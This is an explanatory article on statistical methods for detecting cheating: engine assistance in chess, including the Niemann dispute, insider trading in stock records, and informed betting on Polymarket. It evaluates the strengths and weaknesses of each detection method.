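The helper chose when to give the strong move by comparing how much it would improve the final result with what the helper could expect from waiting. One well-chosen move was worth about 140 Elo points, and two were worth about 255. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand has guessed that a single yes-or-no answer per game, about whether a sacrifice works, could be worth 150 points. The agreement may be a coincidence, since players rated 1500 make much bigger mistakes than grandmasters do, which gives a helper more to correct.

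Help on this scale hardly affects Regan's z-score. If an honest player would have found each of the helped moves 30% of the time, each helped move adds 0.7 matches on average. In the nine-game tournament above, with its 200 moves and corrected standard deviation of 8, one helped move per game would add 6.3 matches, or 0.8 to the z-score. Three per game would add about 2.4. Regan told Time that he can generally catch someone who cheats three times per game over nine games. By this estimate, "catch" must mean finding a score high enough to justify a closer look, because an average score of 5 would require more than six helped moves per game.

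A longer record helps in principle. With one helped move per game, the average z-score would reach 5 after about 360 games. Over that many games, however, errors in the player's rating matter a great deal. An honest player whose rating is 100 points too low will match the engine about 1.5 percentage points more often than the model predicts. This adds 0.4 to the z-score over nine games but 2.4 over 360, because the number of extra matches grows in proportion to the number of moves, while σ grows with the square root of the number of moves. Young players often improve faster than their ratings, and Regan credits teenagers with about 15 extra points for each month that their official rating is out of date.

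Regular cheating also raises a player's rating. If one helped move per game eventually adds 140 points, the model will predict about 0.5 more matches with the computer's moves per game than before. That cancels most of the 0.7 matches that the help adds, so the cheat looks much like an honest player with the higher rating.

### Checking the evidence after every game

Officials want to update the evidence as a tournament goes on, but an ordinary test becomes unreliable if they repeat it after every game and stop when the result looks suspicious. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that they can check after every game without raising the probability of a false positive above a chosen limit.

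The analyst keeps a running total for each player, starting at 1. Each game multiplies the total by a number that is above 1 if the game looks suspicious and below 1 if it looks ordinary. The analyst chooses these multipliers so that they average no more than 1 for an honest player. An honest player's total then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets everything at fair odds. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so a threshold of 100 flags at most 1% of honest players, however long the monitoring continues.

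Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, built an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against honest play, based on when a player's good moves occur. They assumed that honest players make more mistakes as positions get harder, while cheats play unusually well just after a position becomes hard, because that is when they consult the engine. They score each game for this pattern and compare the score with those of 800 honest games. A score that only 1% of honest games would reach multiplies the running measure by about 4.5, and a typical game multiplies it by about 0.64.

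All of the games were simulated. Each had 40 moves by the monitored player, and cheats got help after the hardest positions. With a threshold of 100 and up to 40 games, the power was as follows:

| Helped moves per game, out of 40 | Cheats flagged within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

In a separate run, the method flagged none of 400 honest players over 60 games. It also never flagged a simulated version of Hikaru Nakamura, whose winning streak Kramnik had publicly questioned. Turk and Polson conclude that help on a third of the moves is almost certain to be detected, while help on a handful is very hard to find. In Keren's experiment, help on two moves per game was enough to make an even contest one-sided, so the most efficient cheats use far less help than this method can detect.

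Turk and Polson also constructed cheats that Regan's z-score cannot detect, because the score depends only on the total number of matches and the total loss. They took honest games and moved the good moves to the hardest positions, leaving both totals the same. Their method caught 61% of these cheats within 40 games. It is unclear why anyone would cheat this way. If a player's total loss is unchanged, the extra loss on easy moves cancels what the engine saved on hard ones, so the player benefits only if the hard positions decide the game.

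When the simulated cheats instead got a little help on every move, the timing score ranked a helped game above an honest one only 59% of the time, while a score based on totals did so every time. Turk and Polson therefore recommend using both scores.

The power figures should be treated as optimistic, because the simulated cheats play their good moves one move after a hard position, which is the habit the score was designed to detect. The part of the score that accounted for nearly all of its power compares each move with the difficulty of the positions before and after it, but ignores the difficulty of the position in which it was played. A cheat who plays the engine's move in the hard position itself might be much harder to detect. Honest players might also show the pattern, since solving a hard position often leads to a series of easy, forced moves. A trial on real games with known cases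 of help would show how much these problems matter.

### The Niemann dispute

On September 4, 2022, the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann beat Carlsen, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and later said he believed that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann said he had cheated online when he was 12 and 16, but never in person.

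Regan examined Niemann's games from the previous two years and found nothing unusual. ChessBase reported that Niemann played about as accurately as his rating predicted when he won the Capablanca Memorial that year, a victory some amateurs had questioned, and that his opponents played worse than usual. For FIDE's investigation, Regan analysed the Sinquefield Cup and 13 other in-person tournaments over three years and again found no statistical evidence of cheating.

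Chess.com's report mostly covers online games. It lists 112 games between July 2015 and August 2020 in which Niemann likely cheated, some of them in events with prize money, and states that he confessed in a private call in 2020. The site used a "Strength Score" that measures how closely a player's moves resemble an engine's, along with time spent on each move, browser behaviour, and reviews by grandmasters.

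The Strength Score was not decisive. Niemann scored 85.5 in the games that led to his 2020 ban, and the report compares this with the scores of 24 grandmasters who confessed to cheating, which ranged from about 70 to 103. But the report says that top players can sustain 90 in slow games, and the table includes no honest players at the same fast time controls. The table therefore shows that the site has caught cheats with a wide range of scores, but not how often honest players get the same scores. A judgment that someone cheated has to rest mainly on the confessions and the other evidence.

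TarjeiJS reports in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan largely agreed with Chess.com that Niemann had cheated online, but put the number of games lower, at 32 to 55. This is consistent with Regan's earlier verdict, because nearly all the suspicious online games were more than two years old. Niemann cited Regan's work in a $100 million lawsuit against Carlsen and Chess.com, which the parties settled in 2023. Regan complained that the suit had stretched his statements too far.

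Chess.com agreed that there was no concrete statistical evidence that Niemann had cheated in person. It called his rise the fastest of any top player in modern history, but his Strength Score ranked sixth among 13 comparable players, and he had fewer nearly perfect games than most of them. His rise is hard to interpret because, as Regan notes, nobody had comprehensively studied how quickly young players improve.

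The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon praised the report but wrote that it moved the probability of in-person cheating towards 50%, "no matter which side you started on". Doggers, in *Chess.com*, quotes him as saying that he started at 10–20%, while some people were above 80%. By Bayes' rule, people who agree on how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis should all move in the same direction, so the doubters and the believers could both move towards 50% only if they disagreed about those likelihoods.

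In December 2023, FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. Its investigators had found no evidence that Niemann cheated in person, but the disciplinary panel held that Carlsen's suspicion was reasonable, given Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report. Regan's method cannot detect help on one move per game, as Carlsen objected, but this is true for every grandmaster's record, so it is not evidence against Niemann.

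## How do regulators find insider trading in stock records?

A stock-market record shows who traded, when and at what price, but not what they knew. In the US, the Consolidated Audit Trail tracks every order from the moment somebody places it, in almost real time and across different securities. Nobody logs who had heard about a merger, so investigators have to infer it from the trades and the trader's connections. The nearest equivalent to the record of hidden cards needed to expose a poker cheat is a list of the people who worked on a deal, which investigators have to request from the companies.

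FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) do most of this work. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, watches the markets under contracts with the exchanges. The SEC, a government agency, investigates suspects and takes them to court.

### Starting from the news

FINRA usually starts with an announcement that moved a stock's price. *Insider Trading Detection* (FINRA, 2024), an interview with two FINRA officials, describes how investigators narrow the millions of trades around the news to the most suspicious accounts. They then look for links between those traders and people who knew the news in advance, using evidence such as social media and geographic proximity. An investigation takes six to eight months. In 2023, FINRA sent more than 450 referrals to the SEC and other authorities. Most referrals probably never become SEC cases, since the SEC (2026) counted only 235 standalone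 enforcement actions of all kinds in its latest fiscal year.

Even when an investigation succeeds, the proof may not come from the trades. Tyler Loudon's wife worked on BP's purchase of TravelCenters. He overheard her calls, bought 46,000 TravelCenters shares, and made $1.76 million when the deal became public. Braine recounts in *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* that FINRA sent BP a request for information, which Loudon's wife mentioned to him. He confessed to her a week later, she told her supervisor, and BP's lawyers told FINRA.

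Regulators can also miss insider traders if they search only for trades in the company in the news. Matthew Panuwat knew that another firm was about to buy his employer, so he bought options in a similar company whose shares were likely to rise as a result, and made over $100,000. The SEC sued him, and the court accepted that this "shadow trading" can count as insider trading.

### An event study with invented numbers

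An event study measures how far a stock departed from its normal behaviour around an announcement. Suppose a company announces on a Monday that it has agreed to a takeover, and its price jumps 30%. The analyst first estimates what is normal from an earlier period, say 200 trading days ending a month before. During that period, the stock moved 1.2% on average for each 1% move in the market, and the unexplained part of its daily return had a standard deviation of 1.5%. So

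abnormal return = actual return − 1.2 × market return

| Days before the announcement | Market return | Actual return | Abnormal return | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.1 million |
| 4 | −0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3 million |
| 3 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.0 million |
| 2 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.2 million |
| 1 | −1.0% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.5 million |

The abnormal returns add up to 7.4%. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is 1.5% × √5 ≈ 3.4%, which makes the z-score 2.2. Chance alone would produce a total at least this high in about one five-day period in 73. Volume is normally 1 million shares a day, so the 9.1 million shares traded over the five days are about 4.1 million more than normal. Only 2 of the 196 five-day stretches in the earlier period had as much trading.

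Somebody may have traded on inside information, but a newspaper rumour could have had the same effect, so the analyst examines individual accounts. Suppose 20,000 accounts bought the stock in those five days. One belongs to a fund that bought 200,000 shares, but it buys this stock in most weeks. Another belongs to a dentist who had never put more than $5,000 into a stock, but sold everything else to buy $80,000 worth of this one. The dentist is the better suspect, although the fund made far more money.

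If only one honest purchase in 1,000 is that far out of character, about 20 honest accounts will look like the dentist's. With one real insider among them, the odds are 20 to 1 that any particular suspect is innocent. Suppose that one honest buyer in 500 has a close link to somebody who worked on the deal, and that the insider certainly has one. The odds are then 25 to 1 that a suspect with such a link is guilty. But if investigators count any link at all, such as having attended the same university, perhaps one honest buyer in ten will have one, and the odds are 2 to 1 that a suspect with a link is innocent. Investigators should therefore decide what counts as a link before they look for one.

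### Starting from the trader

*SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) calls a search "security-based" if it starts from one company's news. Since the SEC set up its Market Abuse Unit in 2010, it has also used a "trader-based" approach, with software called ARTEMIS. Fortune (2016) described analysts searching 15 years of trades for people who had repeatedly traded at the right time before corporate news. By then, these searches had led to nine cases, around 7% of the SEC's insider trading cases since 2014.

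Repeated well-timed purchases are strong evidence against luck. Suppose that one ordinary stock purchase in 500 falls in the two weeks before a takeover announcement. Among 10 million honest accounts with 50 purchases each, about 1,500 will have made at least three such purchases, but probably none will have made five.

Skill is again harder to exclude. Some investors specialise in guessing which companies will receive a takeover offer. If, on average, one in 50 of their purchases comes just before an announcement, about one such investor in 300 will have at least five out of 50. Among 10,000 of these specialists, around 30 honest people would have the same record as an insider.

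Investigators can tell a skilled specialist from someone with a source at a law firm by checking what the takeovers have in common. A specialist who is good at spotting takeover targets has no reason to pick only one firm's clients. Suppose there are 20 equally busy law firms and each deal involves two of them. The chance that at least one firm worked on all five of the specialist's deals is only about 1 in 5,000, whereas the trades of someone with a source at a firm would show this pattern.

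The SEC alleged a pattern of this kind against a trader named Yan. According to Arnold & Porter (2019), SEC staff found profitable trades in deals on which a single law firm had advised, and traced them to Yan although the account was in a different name. They linked the information to his wife but did not charge her. Yan allegedly searched the internet for "how sec detect unusual trade" before one of the trades.

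### Measures of informed trading in a whole market

Economists have also tried to detect informed trading without looking at individual accounts. The best-known measure is the probability of informed trading, or PIN, which David Easley and colleagues proposed in 1996. Their model assumes that news arrives on a fraction α of days. Uninformed traders place an average of ε buy orders and ε sell orders every day. On days with news, informed traders add μ orders, all buying if the news is good and all selling if it is bad. The informed share of all orders is then

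PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

The analyst looks for the values of α, μ and ε that make the observed daily numbers of buys and sells most probable. If α is 0.25, μ is 400 and ε is 450, PIN is 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

This describes a stock over a period of weeks or months, not a person. In this example, informed traders place 400 of the 850 buy orders on a day with good news, but the model can't identify which 400. The informed traders may not have broken any law, because the model counts an analyst who worked out the news from public sources the same as a thief who stole it.

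Other measures use prices. Market makers, dealers who constantly offer to buy and sell, lose money to informed traders. If they suspect informed trading, they should widen the spread between their buying and selling prices, and each order should move prices more.

To test such measures, researchers need to know when informed people traded. In *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, Ahern (2018) took these dates from legal documents in all the insider trading cases that the SEC and the Justice Department filed from 2009 to 2013. The cases covered 410 events at 312 companies, and about half of the events were mergers and acquisitions. In the initial tests, none of the standard measures was significantly related to the insiders' trades. Ahern found that insiders who could wait chose days when the stock was easy to trade, and the measures are low on those days. Nearly all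 the measures worked when the information would soon become public and the insiders had to hurry.

That success could be circular, because regulators may have used the same measures to find the cases. When Ahern accounted for whether FINRA had helped with the investigation, only two measures still predicted insider trading. One was order imbalance, the difference between buying and selling. The other differed between versions of the paper. In the 2018 version it was the tendency of buying or selling to continue, and in the version published two years later it was the effective spread, which reflects the prices traders actually pay. The result for order imbalance is therefore more dependable. None of the measures worked for long-lasting information, which is a serious limitation because merger talks often go on for months.

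*Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012) tested PIN on trading by investors who lawfully build up a large stake in a company before they have to disclose it, knowing that the disclosure will probably raise the price. When these investors traded aggressively, PIN was lower than usual, wrongly indicating less informed trading.

### Camouflage

Besides choosing a busy day, an insider can hide by trading less. Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025) model the choice of how much to trade in *Wealth or Stealth?*. An insider who knows what a stock is worth places an order alongside those of N ordinary traders. A market maker sees only the difference between total buying and total selling and sets the price accordingly. When N is large enough, the insider's order barely moves the price, so the profit is proportional to the size of the order. But a larger order makes prosecution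 more likely.

Suppose that an insider who loses in court pays three times the profit, the highest civil penalty in the US. On average, the insider then makes

profit × (1 − 3 × probability of prosecution)

The assumed probability of prosecution in the table is 1 − exp(−(profit / $100,000)²), a function with the same shape as the one Ma and colleagues use.

| Profit before any penalty | Probability of prosecution | Average profit after penalties |
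|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% | $9,700 |
| $20,000 | 4% | $17,600 |
| $35,000 | 12% | $22,900 |
| $50,000 | 22% | $16,800 |
| $70,000 | 39% | −$11,300 |

The insider does best at about $35,000 and leaves the rest of the possible profit alone. A larger crowd makes it safe to trade more. If the order size that carries a given risk grows in proportion to N^β, Ma and colleagues prove that the insider's order grows in proportion to N^γ, where

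γ = min(β, 1/2)

A lower stealth index, γ, means the insider trades more cautiously. When γ is 0, the insider trades on the scale of one ordinary trader. When γ is 1/2, the insider's order is comparable to the net order of all the ordinary traders combined, which grows only with √N because most of their purchases and sales cancel out.

To estimate the index, they used data on 320 defendants whom the SEC charged with insider trading between 1980 and 1989. The median defendant accounted for 11.3% of the stock's volume on the day of the trade. This gave an index of about 0.25, roughly halfway between the two extremes. For cases from 1995 to 2018, the median share was 2.6% and the index was between 0.14 and 0.20. The drop could mean that insiders have become more careful, but the two shares are not strictly comparable because the later one is based on average volume over the previous year instead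 of volume on the day.

The exact values are unreliable. The calibration implies that the average ordinary order was for fewer than two shares, because it attributes all the variation in total volume to the randomness of individual orders. Much of that variation must come from differences between large and small companies. If the average order was 500 shares, about 200 orders would account for the ordinary volume in the 1980s data. The same formulas would then put the index between 0.43 and 0.56, which would mean that an insider trades about as much as the model allows.

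Ma and colleagues also note that their model implies an 11.6% probability of prosecution, close to another study's estimate that authorities detect about 15% of insider trading. But the 11.6% depends only on the assumed penalty and shape of the risk, not on the trading data. It would be 18% if the penalty were twice the profit, and 39% if insiders only had to repay the profit.

The basic trade-off does not depend on these numbers, and it explains why a search based on total volume misses careful insiders. In the event study above, 2.6% of normal daily volume is 26,000 shares, which nobody would notice among a million. But the same order could be the largest the account ever placed, and a series of small trades can all be in the stocks of one law firm's clients. AiSeek's *SEC charges Chetram Balli with insider trading* (2026) summarises a complaint against a document specialist at a law firm.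 The SEC alleges at least eight trades with a total profit of about $55,000, or around $7,000 each, and its Market Abuse Unit used the audit trail to investigate. Insiders can spread trades over several people, but the overlap between those people's trades is itself evidence.

### Learning from past cases

Researchers can train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell unlawful trades from lawful ones instead of choosing the warning signs themselves. Neupane, Griva and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading*, used the forms on which company directors, officers and large shareholders report trades in their own company's stock. They matched the names on the forms with those of defendants in SEC complaints, labelled 1,992 trades as unlawful, and added the same number of randomly chosen trades as lawful examples. Using 110 facts about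 each trade, the person and the company, a classifier from earlier work by two of the team labelled 99.02% of the trades correctly and wrongly flagged 0.93% of the lawful ones.

Half the trades in this sample were unlawful, a far higher share than in the real market. If one reported trade in 1,000 is unlawful, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 trades in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 930. Only about one flagged trade in ten would be unlawful, even if the classifier were still 99% accurate on real trades.

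There are good reasons to doubt that the classifier's accuracy shows how well it detects insider trading. Labelling trades by name can wrongly flag a defendant's lawful trades, or those of a different person with a similar name. Many of the 110 facts describe the company, such as its debts and its share price relative to its book value. If the training and test data both include trades by the same person, the classifier can do well by recognising the company, without learning anything about insider trading. Accuracy was only 89% with a sample of 320 trades. It improved with more data, which could reflect better learning, but having more trades by the same people would also raise it.

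A deeper problem is that every unlawful example comes from someone the SEC caught. Suppose there are 1,000 insiders and the SEC catches 150. A classifier that recognises 99% of insiders who trade like those 150, but only 20% of the other 850, would find about 32% of insiders overall, yet it would still score 99% when tested on known cases. The camouflage model is one reason to expect such a gap, because insiders who trade cautiously are less likely to end up in the training data.

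The same bias affects what researchers conclude about the causes of insider trading. Neupane and colleagues found that directors' trades are more likely to be unlawful, and interpreted this as a causal effect. It could also be that the SEC finds directors easier to catch or more worthwhile to sue. Since the forms cover only a company's insiders and large shareholders, a classifier trained on them would have no examples of trades by outsiders like Loudon or Yan.

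Researchers could reduce the problem by training a classifier on cases that began with market surveillance and testing it on cases that began with an informant's tip, a distinction Ahern makes. Informants also miss some insiders, but a colleague or former spouse who reports one usually does so for reasons that have little to do with the size or timing of the trades.

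## How are informed bettors on prediction markets told from lucky or skilled ones?

Polymarket records every trade on a blockchain, a public ledger, so anyone can study the full history of every account without waiting for a regulator to request it. Each contract eventually pays either a dollar or nothing, and its price works as a probability, which makes it easy to calculate how well an uninformed bettor should do.

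The ledger does not record who owns an account or what the owner knew. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir describe six new accounts that together made about $1.2 million by betting that the US would strike Iran by February 28, 2026. One of them, Magamyman, placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and made about $553,000. Its owner might have known about the attack, guessed well from public signs of preparation, or been lucky.

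### Five warning signs in one score

The law professors Mitts and Ofir looked for similar bets in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each account's bets one market at a time, because an insider may know about only one event. The score combines five signals: the size of the bet compared with other people's bets, its size compared with the account's other bets, its profit, its timing, and whether the account stuck to one side. Mitts explains in a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, that the timing signal picks out bets placed shortly before a market expires.

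The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in what Mitts and Ofir call anomalous profit. In a permutation (randomisation) test, the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

Profit is one of the five signals, so the screen is more likely to flag a bet that wins, even if the bettor knew nothing. Suppose every bet is a coin flip. If the screen flags 23% of winning bets and 10% of losing bets, 70% of the flagged bets will be winners.

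A permutation test can correct for this if it repeats the whole procedure. The analyst would shuffle the outcomes, recalculate every score including the profit signal, flag the top pairs again, and see how often those win. If the analyst shuffles outcomes only among pairs the screen has already chosen, or compares those pairs with ordinary bets, part of the win rate still comes from how the screen chose them. Mitts and Ofir don't specify in their summary which they did, so the 69.9% win rate should be treated as weak evidence of inside information.

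A result 60 standard deviations from chance can rule out luck, but not a flaw in the selection. With 210,718 independent even-money bets, one standard deviation of the win rate is only 0.11 percentage points, so a bias of less than seven points would be enough to produce a result that extreme.

Win rates also mean little without prices. Someone who pays 70 cents for each contract should win 70% of the time without any special knowledge. This matters for bets placed near the end of a market, when many outcomes are nearly certain and the likely winner is expensive.

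Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound", because the screen excludes sales and positions under $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. But the total also includes profits from any lucky or skilled bettors flagged by the screen, so it could overstate the profits from inside information. The average is only about $680 per flagged pair. According to Coinlive, most of the 20 most suspicious trades were bets on the 2024 American election, with profits of about $16 million, and the statistician Harry Crane objected that the ranking relied too heavily on profitability.

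Some of those election bettors had built county-by-county forecasting models. Mitts counts such a model as non-public information, which is why he and Ofir usually write about "informed" trading instead of "insider" trading. An excellent analyst is also informed by that definition, so their screen was not meant to separate insiders from skilled bettors. Mitts describes it as just a statistical screen.

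### Long shots

Analysts can avoid selecting winners with a simple method: choosing bets by features that were fixed before anyone knew the outcome. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, did this for every market that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Its report, *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), defines a long shot as at least $2,500 that one account spends within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. There were 66,425 such bets.

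| Markets | Long shots that won |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Political | 25% |
| Military and defence | 52% |

At fair prices, long shots should win at most 35% of the time on average, because nobody in the sample paid more than that. The political result could therefore be consistent with fair prices, depending on what the bettors paid, but the military result would require a lot of luck.

Chance could have played a larger part than the number of bets suggests, because many bets depend on the same event. Suppose bettors make 1,000 long-shot bets at 20 cents each, with 200 on each of five unrelated events. At fair prices, there is about a 6% chance that three or more of the events happen, in which case at least 60% of the bets win. A few surprising military operations could have a similar effect. The 52% would be easier to judge if we knew how many separate operations the winning bets were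 about.

A high win rate can also mean that the public was wrong. ACDC gives the example of the 2024 presidential election, when the markets underestimated Donald Trump's chances and many long-shot bets on him won. Nobody could have had inside knowledge of how tens of millions of people would vote. But a small group, such as a military command, knows its own decisions in advance. ACDC therefore treats unexpected success in markets on such decisions as a better sign of inside information, though the public may also find these decisions harder to forecast.

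In military markets, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in the last 12 hours before closing. Insiders who wait until an operation is certain could produce this pattern, but so could fast traders, who can buy before the price catches up when a market stays open after the event. To distinguish the two, an investigator would have to compare the times of the bets with the time of the first public reports, which is difficult.

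Copying also adds to the number of suspicious bets. If one insider makes a large bet on an obscure contract, bots and professional traders can see it on the ledger and follow. The copiers win when the insider does, so a screen may flag dozens of accounts when only one person had secret information. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (October 2026) uses simulated and real trades to test how well people can copy successful accounts.

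### A test for repeated skill

Gomez-Cram and colleagues use a randomisation test to check whether an account chose sides better than a coin flip would have. They mainly wanted to explain why prediction markets are accurate. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of them argues that the accuracy comes from an informed minority and that the usual explanation, the wisdom of crowds, is wrong.

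The test covered $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025 and labelled 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled winners. Another 29% made money without passing the test and were classed as lucky winners. These lucky winners took about 69% of all gains, so a list of the most profitable accounts would include many of them.

The 3.14% must be a share of all accounts, including the many that could not have passed the test. Nechepurenko writes that the team tested only accounts with at least ten events, but 54,477 is 3.14% of about 1.73 million, which is nearly every account in the data. The team also gave the label "lucky winner" to accounts that had bet on only one event.

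The test flips a coin for each event, so an account that was right about all of its n events has a p-value of 1/2ⁿ. That is 6.25% for four events and 3.1% for five, so an account with fewer than five events cannot get a p-value below 5%, however much its owner knew.

The test's count of 54,477 skilled winners is weak evidence of skill unless one also knows how many accounts had enough events to pass. If every account did, luck alone would produce about 87,000 passes, more than the test found. If only a quarter did, luck would produce about 22,000, and most of the 54,477 would need another explanation.

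Persistence is better evidence. The team divided the events at random, labelled accounts on one part, and tested them again on the other. Of the accounts that were skilled in the first part, 44% were skilled in the second. If a merely lucky account has a 5% chance of passing again, then even with a test that never misses real skill, at least 41% of the labelled accounts must have had a lasting advantage:

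0.41 × 100% + 0.59 × 5% ≈ 44%

If the second test misses some skilled accounts, the true share is higher. The calculation doesn't depend on how many accounts had records too short to pass, because it starts with those that passed once. For comparison, Nechepurenko cites studies in which only about 10% of mutual-fund managers labeled skilled kept the label.

However, two kinds of unskilled bettor could also pass repeatedly. One is a bettor who likes favourites. Suppose someone buys 90-cent contracts in ten events at fair prices. All ten contracts have a 35% chance of winning together. If they do, the test compares the record with histories in which a coin flip decides the side of each bet, and only one in 1,024 of those does as well. The bettor therefore counts as skilled, although the strategy makes no money on average. Over another ten events, the same bettor would again have a 35% chance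 of passing, which is not far below the 44% that the team observed.

In the null model, bettors choose sides by coin flip, but real people have habits, such as mostly buying favourites. A better null model for this bettor would keep the bets and draw each outcome at random with the probability implied by the price. Ten wins out of ten would then have a p-value of 0.35. It is hard to say how much of the persistence this habit explains without knowing how many accounts share it.

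Randomly dividing a bettor's record into parts can make luck look like lasting skill if the bets all depend on one opinion. A bettor who backed Republicans in twenty races in 2024 could have done well in most of them because of a single national swing. A random division puts some of those races in each part, so the bettor appears to do well repeatedly. Dividing the record by date, with a gap of several months between the parts, would be a more demanding test.

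Bettors who win through skill are usually not cheating. They may include people who react quickly to injury news, model the weather, or exploit price differences between sites, as well as any insiders who bet often. Sports make up 42% of the markets and cryptocurrency another 37%. Nechepurenko proposes testing each category separately, since repeated success in betting on secret military operations is more suspicious than repeated success in betting on basketball. But an account that has bet on 15 events may have bet on only two in geopolitics, which is too few for this test.

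### Accounts that bet on one event and stop

A repeated-skill test cannot catch someone who opens an account, bets once on a secret and leaves. For these accounts Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule. They flagged an account as a suspected insider if it

- opened within seven days before an event
- bet only on that event and never traded again after it was settled
- traded at least $1,000 and made a profit of at least $1,000.

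The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with an average profit of about $15,000 and a median of about $2,800. It relies on how the accounts behaved, because a single win proves so little. The difficulty is that many honest people behave the same way. Nechepurenko lists several groups:

- newcomers who join during a famous event, place one bet and lose interest
- people who open many accounts to collect promotional rewards
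- owners of bots that they built for one event
- regular traders who use a new account each time for privacy
- people who noticed public news before the price reflected it.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 1,950 were insiders. Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that the flagged accounts' buying predicted the final outcomes of markets, with a t-statistic of 8.65 (similar to a z-score). This result is largely circular, because the rule includes only accounts that made at least $1,000, and nearly everyone who makes money on a single event has bought the side that won. Nechepurenko nevertheless takes it as a sign that the rule detects informed trading.

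The ledger makes a better check possible, which is to count the accounts that did exactly the same thing and lost. Suppose that 100 new accounts each spend enough on a single 10-cent contract and then stop. If they are all ignorant and the prices are fair, about 10 will win. If 30 win, the extra winners suggest that about 22 of the 100 were informed:

22 + 0.1 × 78 ≈ 30

So roughly three-quarters of the winners would have been informed. The calculation would not show which ones, but it would estimate how reliable the list of suspects is. Copiers and mispriced contracts would still distort the estimate, and it would be sensible to calculate it separately for elections, sport and military operations.

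The same caution applies to the "Orcas" in a follow-up by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, which uses the name for highly specialised and highly successful accounts. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that ACDC found 556 Orcas, including 152 that made $8 million in military markets and won 97.2% of the time. That figure is high partly because accounts need a high win rate to count as Orcas. The 52% win rate for all military long shots, losers included, is better evidence.

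### How much of the price move came before the news?

Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score, which he introduced in *ForesightFlow* (2026), measures a market instead of an account. It is the share of the total price move that happened before the public learned of the event:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

Suppose a contract opens at $0.10, costs $0.46 just before the news, and pays $1.00. The score is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4, so 40% of the price move came before the news. Like the event studies that regulators use for stocks, this score can flag a suspicious market, but it cannot identify the traders responsible or show that they had secret information. Prices can also rise early on public information. If troops gather at a border for a month, the price of a contract on an invasion should rise before the invasion.

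The score also depends on when the news broke, which can be unclear. One Polymarket contract, with $269 million in trading, asked whether American forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. They entered on April 3, during a rescue operation, and the contract eventually paid out. Nechepurenko calculated a score of +0.113 using the time of the first news reports, and −0.331 using a convenient substitute, one hour before the market was settled.

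The score went from positive to negative because traders doubted that a rescue operation counted as "entering" under the contract's wording. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) explains that the price had already collapsed by the time used for the second score. The two scores fit prices of about 25 cents at the opening, about 33 cents just before the news, and close to zero an hour before settlement. The positive score, taken just before the news, suggests that a little information may have leaked.

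Contracts with deadlines are also hard to score, because their prices normally fall as time passes and nothing happens. Suppose a contract on a strike by June 30 opens at 40 cents and falls to 10 cents by June 27. Insiders then push it up to 15 cents, and the strike happens the next day. The score is (0.15 − 0.40) / 0.60 ≈ −0.42, even though there was a leak. An analyst has to estimate how far the price would have fallen without the insiders, which requires a model of how likely a strike was on each day.

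*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tested this score on 12,708 markets where inside information was plausible, but because of these problems the score could be calculated for only 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when Nechepurenko moved the news time. When he dated a sample of events a second time, the two dates matched in 58% of cases. The median score was negative in every group of markets, and correcting for the passage of time brought some groups much closer to zero but not others.

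He also had a list of 32 markets from publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading. Only one was suitable for the score, a contract on whether the SEC would approve Bitcoin funds, which got 0.012, or almost no leakage. Many of the others used words such as "strike" or "custody", which made it hard to say exactly when the event happened. The score is therefore of little use at present for the military bets that cause the most concern.

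### The case of Gannon Van Dyke

All of these methods need cases in which somebody has established by other means what the bettor knew. The best candidate so far is the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3, 2026. In April, they charged him with using classified information to bet on it.

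The indictment of a soldier who bet on Polymarket alleges that he spent about $33,934 on 13 trades between December 27 and January 2 and made a profit of about $409,881 (ABC News, *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection began in federal court in Manhattan on December 7, 2026, in the first insider trading trial over a prediction market.

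Van Dyke's profit is less incriminating than it looks, and the case against him depends on what he allegedly knew. His bets returned about 13 times their cost. At fair prices, an uninformed bettor has at most a one in 13 chance of doing that, whether through one trade or many.

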